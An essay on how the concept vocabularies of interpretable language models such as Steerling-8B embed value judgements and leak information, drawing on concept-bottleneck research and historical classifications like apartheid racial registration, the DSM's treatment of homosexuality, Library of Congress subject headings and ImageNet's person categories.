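People can argue about "junk food" because they notice the judgement in it. Bell (2024), in *‘Just The Facts’*, uses the term "descriptive masquerade" for thick concepts that people take to be plain descriptions. One of Bell's examples is obesity, which the World Health Organization defines as a body mass index of 30 or more, so anyone with scales and a tape measure can check whether it applies. Yet Bell cites research in which doctors who specialised in treating obesity associated it with being lazy, worthless and stupid. Doctors also tend to assume without evidence that such patients eat badly and don't exercise, which leads to wrong diagnoses.

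Because the measurement is accurate, the concept seems useful and objective, and the judgement that comes with it is harder to challenge. If a concept misdescribes people, better facts can in theory correct it. When the description is accurate, Bell argues, people have to debate whether the facts justify the attitude, and they may not notice the attitude. A critic could reply that the prejudice belongs to the doctors and would survive a change of vocabulary. Bell relies only on the evaluation and the concept going together in practice, and does not try to settle how one attaches to the other.

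A name can also make something seem less serious than it is. Before "sexual harassment" became a familiar term, people called it "flirting" or "chasing around the desk". Women could report what their supervisors had done, but these words made it sound trivial, and those who complained seemed to be overreacting.

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, extend Bell's idea to large language models (LLMs). They imagine a manager who asks a model to pick the most qualified applicant from a pile of CVs. "Qualified" could refer to productivity, leadership or fit with the team. The model may settle on one reading and name a candidate without mentioning the others, so the manager thinks the assessment was objective. They accept that models often have to choose an interpretation to be useful, but object when this hides that there was a choice.

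A legible-by-design model could make that choice visible if its vocabulary listed productivity, leadership and teamwork separately, because the manager could see which of them affected the result. If the vocabulary instead had a single concept named "qualified candidate", the manager could see exactly how much it contributed to the result but still not know whose idea of a qualified candidate it measured.

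### Categories that nature supplies

Some categories seem to follow divisions that exist whether or not anyone has named them. Philosophers call these natural kinds, and the standard example is a chemical element. Every atom of gold has 79 protons, which explains much about how gold behaves. A chemist who grouped gold with pyrite because both are shiny and yellow would make worse predictions, whatever the chemist's values. A defender of concept vocabularies could argue that bone spurs also existed before radiologists named them, and that they help a model grade arthritis because they are real features of the joint. If that is right, better medical knowledge would improve a poor medical vocabulary much more than consulting more people about their values would.

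This is a good answer for much of science and medicine, though somebody still has to decide which of the real divisions belong on a particular list. It doesn't help with "Dessert", which depends on the order in which people eat. Biologists use "female" across species for organisms that produce the larger sex cells, and that distinction does not depend on anyone's opinion of women. But the label on the sentence about Alice rests on a first name, and therefore on customs for naming children, so the biological distinction cannot justify it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues mention language models that label even gender-neutral names "male" or "female".

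John Dupré takes a middle position in *The Disorder of Things* (1993), which he calls promiscuous realism. He thinks the world contains many real similarities and differences, and people can reasonably classify by different ones for different purposes. Botanists long placed garlic and onions in the lily family. Cooks have no use for this grouping, but they are not making a mistake about plants when they group garlic with seasonings instead. They can still make mistakes within their own scheme, such as taking a poisonous daffodil bulb for an onion.

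On Dupré's view, facts can rule out bad categories without determining a single best set. A restaurant groups ice cream with desserts, someone with a milk allergy groups it with dairy products, and a haulage company groups it with things that melt. Each grouping picks out something real. The developers of a general-purpose model therefore can't defend their vocabulary just by showing that its concepts are real. They also have to explain which purposes it serves, and their users' purposes will conflict.

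### Discipline or bookkeeping?

Computer scientists had a similar argument about office software in the 1990s. Terry Winograd, Fernando Flores and their colleagues had designed The Coordinator, a message system based on speech act theory, which sorts utterances by what people do with them, such as making a request or a promise. Before sending a message, users chose its type from a short menu and entered how it related in time to earlier or expected messages. The program tracked the resulting commitments and warned users of possible problems.

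Suchman (1993), in *Do Categories Have Politics?*, argued that this approach carried "an agenda of discipline and control over organization members' actions". What people mean often takes shape as others respond, but The Coordinator required them to declare an intention in advance. It also kept a record that colleagues and managers could later use to call them to account. Flores and his colleagues had written that the system worked best where people were confident of their position and power. Suchman took this to mean that the system helped reproduce the existing social order.

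Suchman compared the users with young car enthusiasts the sociologist Harvey Sacks studied in the 1960s. Adults classed them as "teenagers", but they called themselves "hotrodders" and decided among themselves who counted as one and how a hotrodder should behave. Following Sacks, Suchman saw this as resistance to a category that other people had imposed.

Winograd (1994), in *Categories, Disciplines, and Social Coordination*, answered with the story of his grandfather, who ran a small business out of his pocket, taking money out to pay for goods and putting his customers' money back in. As the business grew, he needed to know what each sum had been for, and his memory was not enough for the tax authorities. A large company cannot work without standard accounts, and two companies cannot settle a deal if each keeps its books in its own way. Winograd argued that shared categories let people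 do things together that they otherwise could not, especially when they rarely meet. He and Flores had not meant their scheme to be a complete theory of conversation. It left room for other approaches, just as people who write down a dance in a standard notation can still study it in other ways.

He nevertheless conceded three points to Suchman:

1. Explicit categories suit some situations better than others. Software of this kind had worked much better for managing engineering changes in a large manufacturing division than for researchers at a telecommunications laboratory.
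2. People can represent a situation successfully only with the participation of those who live in it.
3. It is dangerous to believe that any representation captures what is meaningful to the people in a situation.

The second concession is hard to put into practice for anyone who builds a general language model, because the model represents the situations of almost everybody. A hospital can bring its nurses together to discuss a list of nursing tasks, but no comparable group exists to consult about 33,000 concepts drawn from the web.

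The bookkeeping example gives some support to both sides. A company's accounts allow strangers to trade with it, but they may leave out the river it pollutes until someone charges it for the damage. A shared scheme can be useful even if it is biased, and the bias may be a reason to change the scheme rather than abandon it. Shared concept vocabularies have some of the same benefits. If every auditor used a private list of concepts, it would be hard to compare their findings or to tell whether a fault in one version of a model had persisted in the next.

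The comparison is weaker for the people the categories describe. Users of The Coordinator labelled their own messages, and Suchman cites reports that they ignored some parts of the system and adapted others. Winograd also expected people to reinterpret whatever tools they found. A loan applicant has much less freedom to do this, because the bank's model assigns the concepts and the applicant may never find out which ones it used.

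## What happens to the things a vocabulary leaves out?

The bank clerk could only have approved the applicant with a good repayment history by falsifying one of the model's existing scores. Training can distort a model's scores in much the same way without anyone intending it. When the list of concepts lacks something that would help with a prediction, the model either can't use that information, which makes it less accurate, or uses it under the name of another concept, which makes the names less trustworthy.

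### A savings club with no concept of its own

Suppose 100 people apply for a loan, and the bank's model uses only one concept, "stable income". Fifty applicants earn a regular wage, and all of them would repay. Of the other fifty, thirty belong to a savings club, whose members pay into a common pot every month and take turns drawing from it. All thirty would repay with the club's help, and the remaining twenty would default. Each applicant's file records whether they belong to a club, but the model has no concept for membership.

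| Applicants | Would repay | "Stable income" as yes or no | "Stable income" as a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 with a regular wage | All | 1 | 0.9 |
| 30 club members | All | 0 | 0.3 |
| 20 others | None | 0 | 0.1 |

If the concept can only be present or absent, the model has to treat the last fifty people alike. Refusing them all would be wrong thirty times and approving them all twenty times, so the most accurate rule is to approve everyone. A bank may well prefer a different rule, since a default often costs more than a repaid loan earns. If it costs more than 1.5 times as much, refusing all fifty is more profitable than approving them, and thirty reliable borrowers go without a loan because of a gap in the list.

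Now suppose that the score can take any value from 0 to 1. Training can settle on the values in the last column, with a rule that approves anyone above 0.2, and the model then makes no errors. The concept scores also look perfect, because if a score above 0.5 counts as "present", the model has labelled all 100 incomes correctly. But this is a case of leakage, because a score of 0.3 indicates that someone belongs to the club, not that their income is slightly more stable than a non-member's.

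A clerk who doesn't know the code can cause errors by correcting a score. Suppose the clerk sees 0.3 for somebody without a regular wage and changes it to the true value, 0. The model then refuses a person who would have repaid. If the clerk corrected every such file, the model would make 30 errors, more than the yes-or-no version made.

Researchers measure what a list is missing by asking how much the input could still reveal about the answer to someone who already knew the true value of every concept. In symbols, this is

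I(Y; X | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | C, X),

where Y is the answer, X is the input, C is the set of concepts, and H stands for uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. Knowing that an applicant has a regular wage leaves no uncertainty about repayment. For the other fifty, the chance of repayment is 60%, which leaves 0.97 bits, nearly as much as a coin toss. The average over all 100 applicants is about 0.49 bits. Since the files would remove all of this uncertainty, the list is missing 0.49 bits. Someone who knew nothing about an applicant would start with 0.72 bits, so "stable income" supplies only about a third of the useful information in the files.

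A list of concepts is complete for a task when I(Y; X | C) is close to zero, meaning that the input X adds almost no information about the target Y once the concepts C are known. The same list can be badly incomplete for another task.

### Accurate concepts can still leak

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example. A model recommends cancer treatments from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade, which describes how aggressive the tumour looks under a microscope. If the cancer has spread, the right treatment depends on the rest of the body, which those concepts don't cover. The model may then learn to encode signs of spread in its score for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would also change the information about spread, and could get a different recommendation for a reason unrelated to the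 grade.

Parisini and colleagues measure this leakage by calculating how much a concept's score reveals about the answer, subtracting how much the concept's true value reveals, and dividing by the total uncertainty about the answer. The loan model would have a leakage of about 0.67 on this 0-to-1 scale. They also measure leakage between concepts, where one concept's score carries extra information about another.

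They found that high accuracy can hide the problem. Two of their models, trained on artificial images of shapes, both had 100% accuracy on the concepts and the final task. When the researchers replaced the models' concept scores with the true values, one model's task accuracy didn't change, while the other's fell by 67 percentage points. They then removed a large share of the concepts from five datasets, including the bird photographs and a skin-lesion dataset, and found more leakage in 14 of the 15 kinds of model they compared. Putting more weight on the concept loss reduced leakage but did not reliably prevent it.

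Leakage can occur even when the list of concepts is complete. If the last step of a model is a simple weighted sum but the concepts affect the answer in a more complicated way, training tends to encode the complications in the concept scores. Rounding the scores to yes or no and training the last step separately prevents leakage, but then any gap in the list lowers accuracy. Parisini and colleagues advise developers to test, before building anything, how well the true concept values predict the answer. If even a flexible classifier does badly and nobody can supply more concepts, they consider the task unsuited to a concept-based model.

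Their strongest warning concerns concept embedding models, which replace the single score for each concept with a list of numbers, leaving much more room for extra information. On the bird photographs, these models stayed about as accurate when researchers removed up to 90% of the concepts, so most of their accuracy probably doesn't depend on the vocabulary.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training objective, in which the concept loss rewards a score for containing its concept but nothing penalises it for containing other information. They deliberately left some factors off the concept lists, then trained separate networks to recover those factors from the models' internal scores. One task was to recognise an object's shape, and the list omitted the object's horizontal and vertical positions.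 Beyond what the listed concepts revealed, the scores of an ordinary concept bottleneck model removed 28% of the uncertainty about the horizontal position, which was relevant to the task, and 7% of the uncertainty about the vertical position, which wasn't.

Almudévar and colleagues then added a penalty for any part of a concept's score that the concept did not explain. At its strongest, the penalty cut accuracy on the shape task from 99.9% to 24.9%, so most of the original model's success had depended on information outside its list of concepts. This was an extreme case, because the listed concepts were poor guides to shape. On the bird task, the researchers left out 15 of 27 groups of attributes, and the same penalty reduced accuracy only from 77.6% to 73.5%.

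### Is all leakage bad?

A developer may reasonably decide that eliminating all leakage isn't worth it. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, since concept labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a later task will need. On this view, developers should control leakage rather than try to eliminate it.

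Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The model must keep the useful information that the concept list lacks (sufficiency), and the information about each named concept must stay in the part that changes when a person corrects that concept (localisation). A loan model with benign leakage would record club membership in a separate, unnamed number and give all fifty people without a wage a 0 for "stable income". A clerk could then correct someone's income without erasing the record of their club membership.

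To test the idea, Espinosa Zarlenga trained models to identify bird species using a list of only 22 concepts. A strict model, which could use only those concepts, identified 47.6% of the birds correctly. Another model could also use 500 unnamed numbers. An extra loss trained it to give the right answer when it received the true concept values. It identified 73.3% of the birds correctly and was almost as good as the strict model at recognising the concepts. The two models relied on similar concepts. Of the five that mattered most for each species, an average of 4.3 were the same, compared with 4.5 for two strict models trained from different random starting points. Without the extra loss, the overlap was 2.0.

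The extra accuracy seems to come from information outside the concept list. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that when the list for animal photographs was incomplete, models with a side channel were more accurate than a simple classifier given the true value of every listed concept. Side channels helped much less when the list was complete.

Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that a strict model with an incomplete list can't fully explain its predictions either, so it has no advantage here. That is true if explaining a prediction means giving every reason why a bird belongs to a species. But if the strict model rounds its scores to yes or no, a reader can see everything its last step used, even when the prediction is poor. In the leaky model, 500 unnamed numbers add about 26 percentage points of accuracy. That is a good trade-off for identifying birds, but someone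 refused a loan may want to know what information those numbers contain. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that models can learn unfair shortcuts from leaked information, but treats this as a general problem with neural networks.

Four months later, *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), which Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote, showed that the two conditions are not enough. It proved that a model can come arbitrarily close to meeting both and still make much worse predictions after a person corrects a concept. The model's last step may have learned to combine the unnamed numbers with the usual mistakes in the concept scores, so removing a mistake disrupts the combination.

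They also measured how often this happens. They drew up 80 lists of 50 bird concepts, trained models with side channels on each list, and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With the extra loss from the earlier work, the models did slightly better on average once all 50 concepts were right. But in 91.2% of the orders, the model at some point did worse than with no corrections. A new loss that penalises harmful corrections reduced this to 51.4% and left accuracy at about 78%. Harm was more common when the list was less complete. This matters because a doctor or a loan officer will usually correct two or three concepts and leave the rest.

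### How much of Steerling-8B's output comes from its list?

Steerling-8B has two places for whatever its known concepts miss, the discovered concepts and the residual. To measure how much it relies on them, Madsen and colleagues split the score of each predicted word into a contribution K from known concepts, D from discovered concepts and R from the residual. They then average

(|K| + |D|) / (|K| + |D| + |R|).

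| Stage of training | Known and discovered concepts | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| After the main run | 85.1% | 14.9% |
| After further training | 87.6% | 12.4% |
| After training to follow instructions | 89.3% | 10.7% |

The residual's share falls at each stage. But these figures combine known and discovered concepts, and the formula doesn't distinguish contributions that raise a word's score from those that lower it. Suppose the known concepts add 5 points, the discovered concepts subtract 5 and the residual adds 1. By the formula, concepts account for 91% of the prediction, although their contributions cancel out and leave only the residual's 1 point. Such cases are probably not typical, since removing the residual had little effect on several benchmarks.

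The figures also don't measure leakage within the known concepts. Each concept's strength can take any value from 0 to 1, so it could hold a code like the loan model's 0.3. To guard against this, Madsen and colleagues began training by giving the output layer the correct concept labels instead of the model's own estimates, so that training could not hide extra information in those estimates. They did this only half the time during the main run and then phased it out, because the finished model has to work without labels. The model therefore learned to follow instructions without this protection. During that last stage, their measure of overlap between known and discovered concepts rose from 1.55 to 2.86 (lower is better). Overlap is different from leakage, but it makes a user who turns off a known concept more likely to leave some of the same information active elsewhere.

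Guide Labs reports that Steerling-8B scores 96.2% on a standard test of detecting known concepts. This means that, given one passage with a concept and one without, the model assigns the concept a higher strength in the first about 96% of the time. Good detection doesn't rule out leakage, as the two shape models with perfect concept accuracy show.

Critics of concept training also object that it can make a model look more readable than it is. Correct concept labels are good evidence about a model that wasn't trained to produce them, but once training rewards the labels, a model can get them right while relying on something else for its output. Steerling-8B answers part of this objection because the concept contributions it lists are part of the calculation that produces its output. A user can be sure that the number labelled "court procedure" affected the next word, but not that it represents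 only court procedure. Developers could test directly for other information in the known concepts by trying to recover deliberately omitted facts from those concepts alone, as Almudévar and colleagues did with object positions.

### People who end up under "other"

People who keep records by hand usually have a category for cases that fit nowhere else, such as "other" or "not elsewhere classified". Bowker and Star call these residual categories and observe that every classification system has them. They urge designers to look at who ends up there, because the system makes those people effectively invisible. Residual categories can still be useful. For example, a doctor who records "other" instead of guessing at a diagnosis keeps an error out of the statistics.

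People in such a category may have nothing in common except that the list did not provide for them. The fifty loan applicants without a regular wage are in such a category, even though nobody has labelled them "other". The model groups the thirty who would repay with the twenty who wouldn't, and treats them all the same.

An explicit "other" box at least lets someone count how many people tick it and read what they write beside it. If the number grows, the list probably needs revising. Developers could use a model's residual in a similar way. The residual might be much larger than the 10.7% average for text about some subjects or communities, and comparing them would help show where the vocabulary lacks concepts.

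Sometimes the people concerned have no word for their experience either. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker discusses Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s after a professor repeatedly molested her. When she applied for unemployment benefits, an investigator asked why she had left. The term "sexual harassment" was not yet in use, and Wood said her reasons were personal, an answer that was true and fitted the form but concealed what had happened. The authorities rejected her claim.

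Fricker calls this hermeneutical injustice. People suffer it when they can't make sense of an important experience, or can't explain it to others, because their group has had too little influence on the concepts their society shares. A patient whose disease no doctor has yet identified may suffer just as much from the lack of a concept, but Fricker regards this as bad luck rather than injustice because unequal influence didn't cause it.

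The savings club is a slightly different case because its members already have words for it, such as susu in Ghana and tanda in Mexico. Gaile Pohlhaus (2012), in *Relational Knowing and Epistemic Injustice*, argues that marginalised groups often develop useful concepts that more powerful people refuse to learn. That would describe a bank that had heard of the clubs and still left them off its list. The remedy also differs, because Wood and other women had to work out a name for what had happened to them, while the bank only has to ask its applicants.

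Leaving a concept out of a vocabulary doesn't always wrong someone. For example, a vocabulary taken from web pages might lack a rare mineral, but no group of people would be less well understood as a result. There is a stronger case for calling a gap unjust if the concept is missing because the people who use it rarely get to write the kind of text that developers collect.

Leakage can give these people the right decision without recording the reason for it. With the leaky loan model, all thirty club members get their loans, but their records show only a weak score for "stable income". If the bank retrains the model and the code disappears, they may lose access to credit without anyone at the bank knowing why. They also can't easily appeal by citing their club membership, because it officially played no part in the decision.

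### Why deleting race leaves its influence behind

Developers sometimes leave a concept out on purpose. A bank might remove race from a model's vocabulary to stop it from discriminating, but the model can often reconstruct much of the missing information from other facts, called proxies.

Suppose a bank has equal numbers of applicants from two racial groups who are equally able to repay. Its clerks have approved 80% of the first group and 40% of the second. The bank trains a model on these decisions and deletes race, but keeps each applicant's home district. 90% of the first group live in the north and 90% of the second live in the south, so the past approval rates were 76% in the north and 44% in the south. A model that reproduces those rates will approve about 73% of the first group and 47% of the second. Deleting race narrows the gap from 40 percentage points to about 26 when district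 is the only proxy for race. Adding names, schools and shopping habits could widen it again.

Discrimination can also survive when nobody is trying to imitate biased decisions. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined American software that helped choose patients for extra care. The software did not use race, but it used each patient's predicted cost as a measure of need. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the software underestimated how much help Black patients needed. The researchers calculated that correcting this would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

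In a concept model, the missing information may end up in a score such as "long residence", in a discovered concept or in the residual. A short list of yes-or-no concepts offers some protection. Three such concepts allow only eight combinations, so an auditor can check how closely each combination is associated with race, which is harder to do with 500 unnamed numbers.

However, the auditor needs to know the applicants' race. A bank that deletes this information from all its records loses the simplest way to find out whether its model discriminates. Where the law allows, the bank could keep the information for testing and bar the model from using it in decisions.

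Turning off a concept in a finished model has similar limits. When a user suppresses a concept in Steerling-8B, the software pushes the model's internal state away from that concept's direction and lowers the scores of words that match it. Suppressing the concept of a racial group should make the model less likely to write about that group, but it doesn't remove what an applicant's name or address reveals about race through other concepts.

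Adding a concept can create a proxy too. Savings clubs are more common in some immigrant communities than in the general population, so a "savings club" concept would let the model give thirty reliable borrowers credit for their membership, but it would also be a clue to their ethnicity. With the concept listed, an auditor can at least see that membership counts in an applicant's favour, and would notice if a later version of the model began to count it against them.

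## What have earlier classifications done to the people they sorted?

The loan applicants and their savings club are fictional, but governments, doctors, librarians and computer scientists have all drawn up categories for real people. In four well-documented cases, people objected to the categories and the institutions responsible eventually changed or dropped them.

| Categories | Who wrote them | Adopted | Changed | Time between |
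|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race in South Africa | Parliament and census officials | 1950 | Repeal in 1991 | 41 years |
| Homosexuality as a mental disorder | American Psychiatric Association | 1952 | Removal in 1973, and of the last replacement in 1987 | 21 or 35 years |
| "Illegal aliens" as a library subject | Library of Congress | 1980 | Replacement in 2021 | 41 years |
| Kinds of person in ImageNet | Dictionary makers, then computer scientists | 2009 | Removals from 2019 | 10 years |

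### A race for every citizen

The National Party came to power in South Africa in 1948 and introduced apartheid, which separated people by race in almost every part of life. The system required everyone to have exactly one race. Parliament passed the Population Registration Act in 1950, and the census director assigned each person a race based on their answers to the 1951 census. Bowker and Star describe four basic groups: Europeans, Asiatics, "coloured" people of mixed race, and "natives", whom officials divided further. The classification determined where people could live, what work they could do, which schools would take them, and which ambulance could pick them up.

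Nobody had a workable definition of race. South African officials at first classified people by appearance and general acceptance instead of ancestry. Bowker and Star suggest this was presumably because nearly all white South Africans had some traceable black African ancestry. An average case took about twelve minutes. Some officials felt people's earlobes or asked whether they slept in a bed, and black South Africans described a test in which police put a pencil in someone's hair to see whether it stayed there. In one family, officials classified one twin as coloured and the other as African.

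About 100,000 people applied for reclassification, and few succeeded. Appeals took fourteen months on average. Children waiting to be reclassified as white could not go to white schools, but going to a coloured school could count as evidence that they were coloured, so several took correspondence courses. According to figures for 1968, the authorities moved 91 people from coloured to white, all at their own request, and nine from white to coloured, only one of whom had asked for the change.

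Sandra Laing's parents were white, but her skin was darker than theirs. In 1966, when she was ten, her school expelled her because officials now considered her coloured. She could legally keep living with her family only as a registered servant. Her parents appealed, and after two years she was officially white again, but other white parents still did not want her in their children's schools. She became estranged from her family and later applied for another reclassification so that she could live legally with a black man. In other families, the lighter-skinned members passed as white and moved away. People called their darker relatives "window lookers" because they would stare into shop windows to avoid greeting the lighter ones in the street.

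The South African Institute of Race Relations pleaded with the government to leave people in the group where they felt most at ease. Others exploited the law's vagueness. David Wong, born in China to Chinese parents, obtained a white identity card after his neighbours in Durban swore that they accepted him as white. Parliament then amended the law so that people who said they were of a particular descent would belong to that group. *The Book of Life* (2014), a history of the population register, describes how officials had moved by the late 1960s from judging whether a community accepted someone to looking up that person's descent in their records. Parliament repealed the act in 1991, but later governments kept using the racial labels to direct help to the groups that apartheid had harmed.

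### A diagnosis and a ballot

The first edition of the American Psychiatric Association's Diagnostic and Statistical Manual, in 1952, listed homosexuality as a "sociopathic personality disturbance", and the second, in 1968, listed it as a "sexual deviation". According to *Out of DSM* (Drescher, 2015), psychiatrists had drawn their conclusions from people who came to them for treatment, and some theories came from studies of prisoners. In the late 1950s the psychologist Evelyn Hooker compared 30 gay men with 30 heterosexual men, none of them psychiatric patients. She found no more signs of disturbance among the gay men, but most American psychiatrists ignored such research.

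The diagnosis also affected people who never saw a psychiatrist. In *Homosexuality and Sexual Orientation Disturbance* (1973), the American Psychiatric Association's explanation of its change of policy, the psychiatrist Robert Spitzer acknowledged that gay people had lost civil rights because others treated them as mentally ill and expected them to prove they were competent and stable.

Gay activists disrupted the association's annual meetings in 1970 and 1971, and then won places on its panels. In 1972 John Fryer, a gay psychiatrist, spoke in disguise as "Dr. H Anonymous" about discrimination against gay people in the profession. Spitzer, who was on the committee responsible for the manual's terms, asked what the other disorders had in common. He concluded that a disorder must regularly cause distress or generally impair how people function, and many gay people had neither problem. He argued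 that if falling short of what society considered optimal were enough, the manual would also have to include celibacy, vegetarianism and racism. In December 1973 the association's trustees voted to remove homosexuality from the manual.

Psychoanalysts who disagreed petitioned for a referendum of members. Schmeck (1974) reported in the *New York Times* on 8 April that members upheld the decision by 5,854 votes to 3,810, with 367 abstentions, and that about half did not vote. Eight psychiatrists soon demanded a new referendum. Kihss (1974) explained in *8 Psychiatrists Are Seeking New Vote on Homosexuality as Mental Illness* that they objected because leading members of the association had signed a letter urging support for the trustees that a gay rights organisation had conceived and paid for.

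Drescher points out that the ballot asked members whether they favoured the trustees' decision and, by extension, the process behind it, not whether homosexuality was an illness. This is right about the wording, although many members presumably voted on the underlying question anyway.

The change was also smaller than it looked. The manual reassigned code 302.0 to "sexual orientation disturbance", a diagnosis for people who were distressed by their attraction to their own sex or wanted to change it. Drescher argues that this legitimized therapies that tried to make gay people heterosexual. The broader entry for sexual deviations still covered people attracted to anything "other than people of the opposite sex", and the association acknowledged in a footnote that this contradicted the new thinking. It dropped the last of the replacement diagnoses in 1987.

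### A library heading and Congress

The Library of Congress maintains a list of subject headings that libraries in many countries use in their catalogues. This list is separate from the shelf classification that Guide Labs used to describe its concepts. The Library added the heading "Aliens, Illegal" in 1980 and changed it to "Illegal aliens" in 1993. It chose these words by literary warrant, the principle that a heading should cover a topic in published works and use their terminology. By that standard "Illegal aliens" was a good heading, because authors and lawyers used the phrase. Madsen and colleagues give a similar defence of the contents of their concept list, which they say reflect the text they started from.

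In 2014 students in an immigration reform coalition at Dartmouth College asked the Library of Congress to replace the subject heading "Illegal aliens" with a more accurate and less offensive term, according to the AP report *Library of Congress cancels 'illegal aliens' subject heading*. Dartmouth formally requested "Undocumented immigrants". The Library refused. It later explained in an announcement, reproduced in *Library of Congress to Cancel the Subject Heading “Illegal Aliens”* (Taylor, 2016), that some of the people concerned do not intend to immigrate, that many have documents of some kind, and that legal dictionaries used "illegal aliens".

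These were reasonable objections to the proposed wording, but they did not show that the existing wording was harmless. In March 2016 the Library decided that the phrase had become pejorative. It planned to use the headings "Noncitizens" and "Unauthorized immigration" together, so that illegality would describe an act instead of a person.

Members of Congress tried to stop the change. In a report on the Library's funding bill, a House committee told the Library to keep, as far as practicable, headings that matched the language of federal immigration law. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch*, a guide to that year's funding, records that an attempt to delete the instruction failed by 24 votes to 25. The bill never became law. The American Library Association's *Resolution on Replacing the Library of Congress Subject Heading "Illegal Aliens"* (2021) noted that under the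 2017 funding settlement, the Library only had to publish its procedure for changing headings and consider statutory language among other sources.

The Library kept the old heading for another four years. By June 2020, about forty libraries and library systems had replaced it in their own catalogues. In November 2021, seven years after the students' petition, the Library replaced it with "Noncitizens" and "Illegal immigration". The American Library Association's *ALA Welcomes Removal of Offensive ‘Illegal aliens’ Subject Headings* (2021) praised the decision, but other librarians objected that the second heading still used the word "illegal".

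Arguments about other headings have continued. *Seeking Approval, Confronting Objectivity* (Bailund, Tomaras and colleagues, 2026) examines proposals that the Library rejected between 2005 and 2024. In 2008 the Library rejected "Water scarcity" in favour of "Water-supply", which did not require a judgement about how much water there was. In 2024 it rejected "White flight", the movement of white people out of areas becoming more racially mixed, partly because it preferred neutral terms. Bailund and colleagues argue that such neutrality hides prejudice, and that the Library should judge proposals by whether they are equitable. A collection of rejections can't show whether the Library is stricter about race than about other topics, and the Library has reversed some of these decisions. But books about water shortages are harder to find if the catalogue mixes them with every other book on water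 supply.

The Library has also refused changes because of the work involved. In 2020 it declined to replace "Juvenile delinquents" with "Juvenile prisoners", saying that it would be practically impossible to examine everything already under the old heading. It moved quickly in August 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to call Lake Ontario "Lake America". Within days the Library of Congress (2026) proposed the new heading without a comment period, citing a 1947 law on standard place names. ACRLog's *Library of Congress* (2026), a post on a blog for academic librarians, reports that the Library approved the change eight days after scheduling it. The post attributes this to fear of retribution, though the Library normally follows the federal board on place names. Renaming a lake is also easier than dividing a subject, because the same books stay together and the old name can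 redirect readers to the new one. But the Library usually allows three weeks for comments, and it chose not to do so here.

### Dictionary entries as labels for photographs

ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million labelled photographs that researchers use to train and test image-recognition models. Its makers launched it in 2009 and took its categories from WordNet, a database of English words grouped by meaning, which the psychologist George Miller and his colleagues at Princeton University began in the 1980s. WordNet includes insults, as a dictionary should, because readers may want to know what they mean. But ImageNet's makers searched the web for pictures to match WordNet's nouns, so some photographs of strangers were labelled with insults.

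In *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2020), Kaiyu Yang and colleagues, including some of ImageNet's original makers, audited the dataset's 2,832 categories under "person". Twelve graduate students helped them identify 1,593 categories as unsafe. Some, such as racial slurs, were offensive in any context, and others, such as labels for religion or sexual orientation, could cause offence when applied to a photograph. Online workers then rated how easily each of the remaining 1,239 categories brought an image to mind. Only 158 passed, fewer than 6% of the original categories. Nobody can see from a photograph that a person is a philanthropist, so a model that learns to apply this label has to go by clothes, age or skin colour.

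The problem became widely known in September 2019, when the researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen put ImageNet Roulette online. Visitors uploaded pictures of themselves and saw which "person" categories a model assigned them, and some received racist labels. The ImageNet team had already been studying the problem for about a year, and announced that month that it would remove the unsafe categories, which contained about 600,000 images. The response may have taken a decade partly because most researchers used a smaller selection of 1,000 categories that included hardly any kinds of person. Removing images from the official collection did not affect copies that researchers had already downloaded.

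### People who respond to their categories

The philosopher Ian Hacking used the term "looping effect" for what can happen when people learn how others classify them. Experts describe a kind of person, and some of the people described then change how they behave or think of themselves, either to fit the description or to resist it. The description no longer matches them, so the experts revise it, and people may react to the new version too.

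One of Hacking's examples is multiple personality. In *Making Up People* (2006), he recounts how a few psychiatrists began to diagnose it around 1970, after some sensational cases. The early patients had two or three personalities each. More unhappy people then began to show the symptoms that doctors expected, and within a decade the average was 17. A chemist's description of gold cannot change gold this way, because gold cannot be aware of it. Muhammad Ali Khalidi, another philosopher, has objected that human categories can change other things too, as breeders' ideas of a good dog have changed dogs. In either case, using a description can change what it describes, so that the description goes out of date.

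Drescher traces the word "homosexual" to the journalist Károli Mária Kertbeny, who coined it in 1869 in a pamphlet against a Prussian law that made sex between men a crime. In 1886 the psychiatrist Richard von Krafft-Ebing adopted the word for what he considered a disease. In the mid-twentieth century some gay organisations accepted the theory that homosexuality was an illness, which seemed better than being called immoral. Others fought the theory and helped bring about the American Psychiatric Association's 1973 decision to stop classifying homosexuality as a mental disorder.

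In South Africa, people who wanted to be officially classified as white changed their language, friends and churches, and could then present their new lives as evidence that they were white. In the 1970s the Black Consciousness movement encouraged African, coloured and Asian people to unite as black. Bowker and Star cite a survey from this period in which most coloured respondents disapproved of passing as white, mainly out of loyalty to the coloured group. Twenty years earlier, the main objection had been the harm to families.

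A model with a fixed vocabulary can't follow changes like these. "Queer" was once mainly an insult, and many people now use it to describe themselves. A model that learned a concept from labels marking the word as abuse will keep classifying it that way until someone retrains the model, even if the concept is renamed. An ordinary language model's knowledge of usage also goes out of date, but a legible-by-design model carries an added risk because an auditor may trust a familiar name whose meaning has shifted since the developers made the labels.

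### How far the comparison with AI models holds

Apartheid officials recorded each person's race, and the police and courts enforced it. Concepts in a language model are less binding, since each may have only a slight effect on the output. If Steerling-8B wrongly classifies the Alice who likes ice cream as female, the mistake may not change what it writes.

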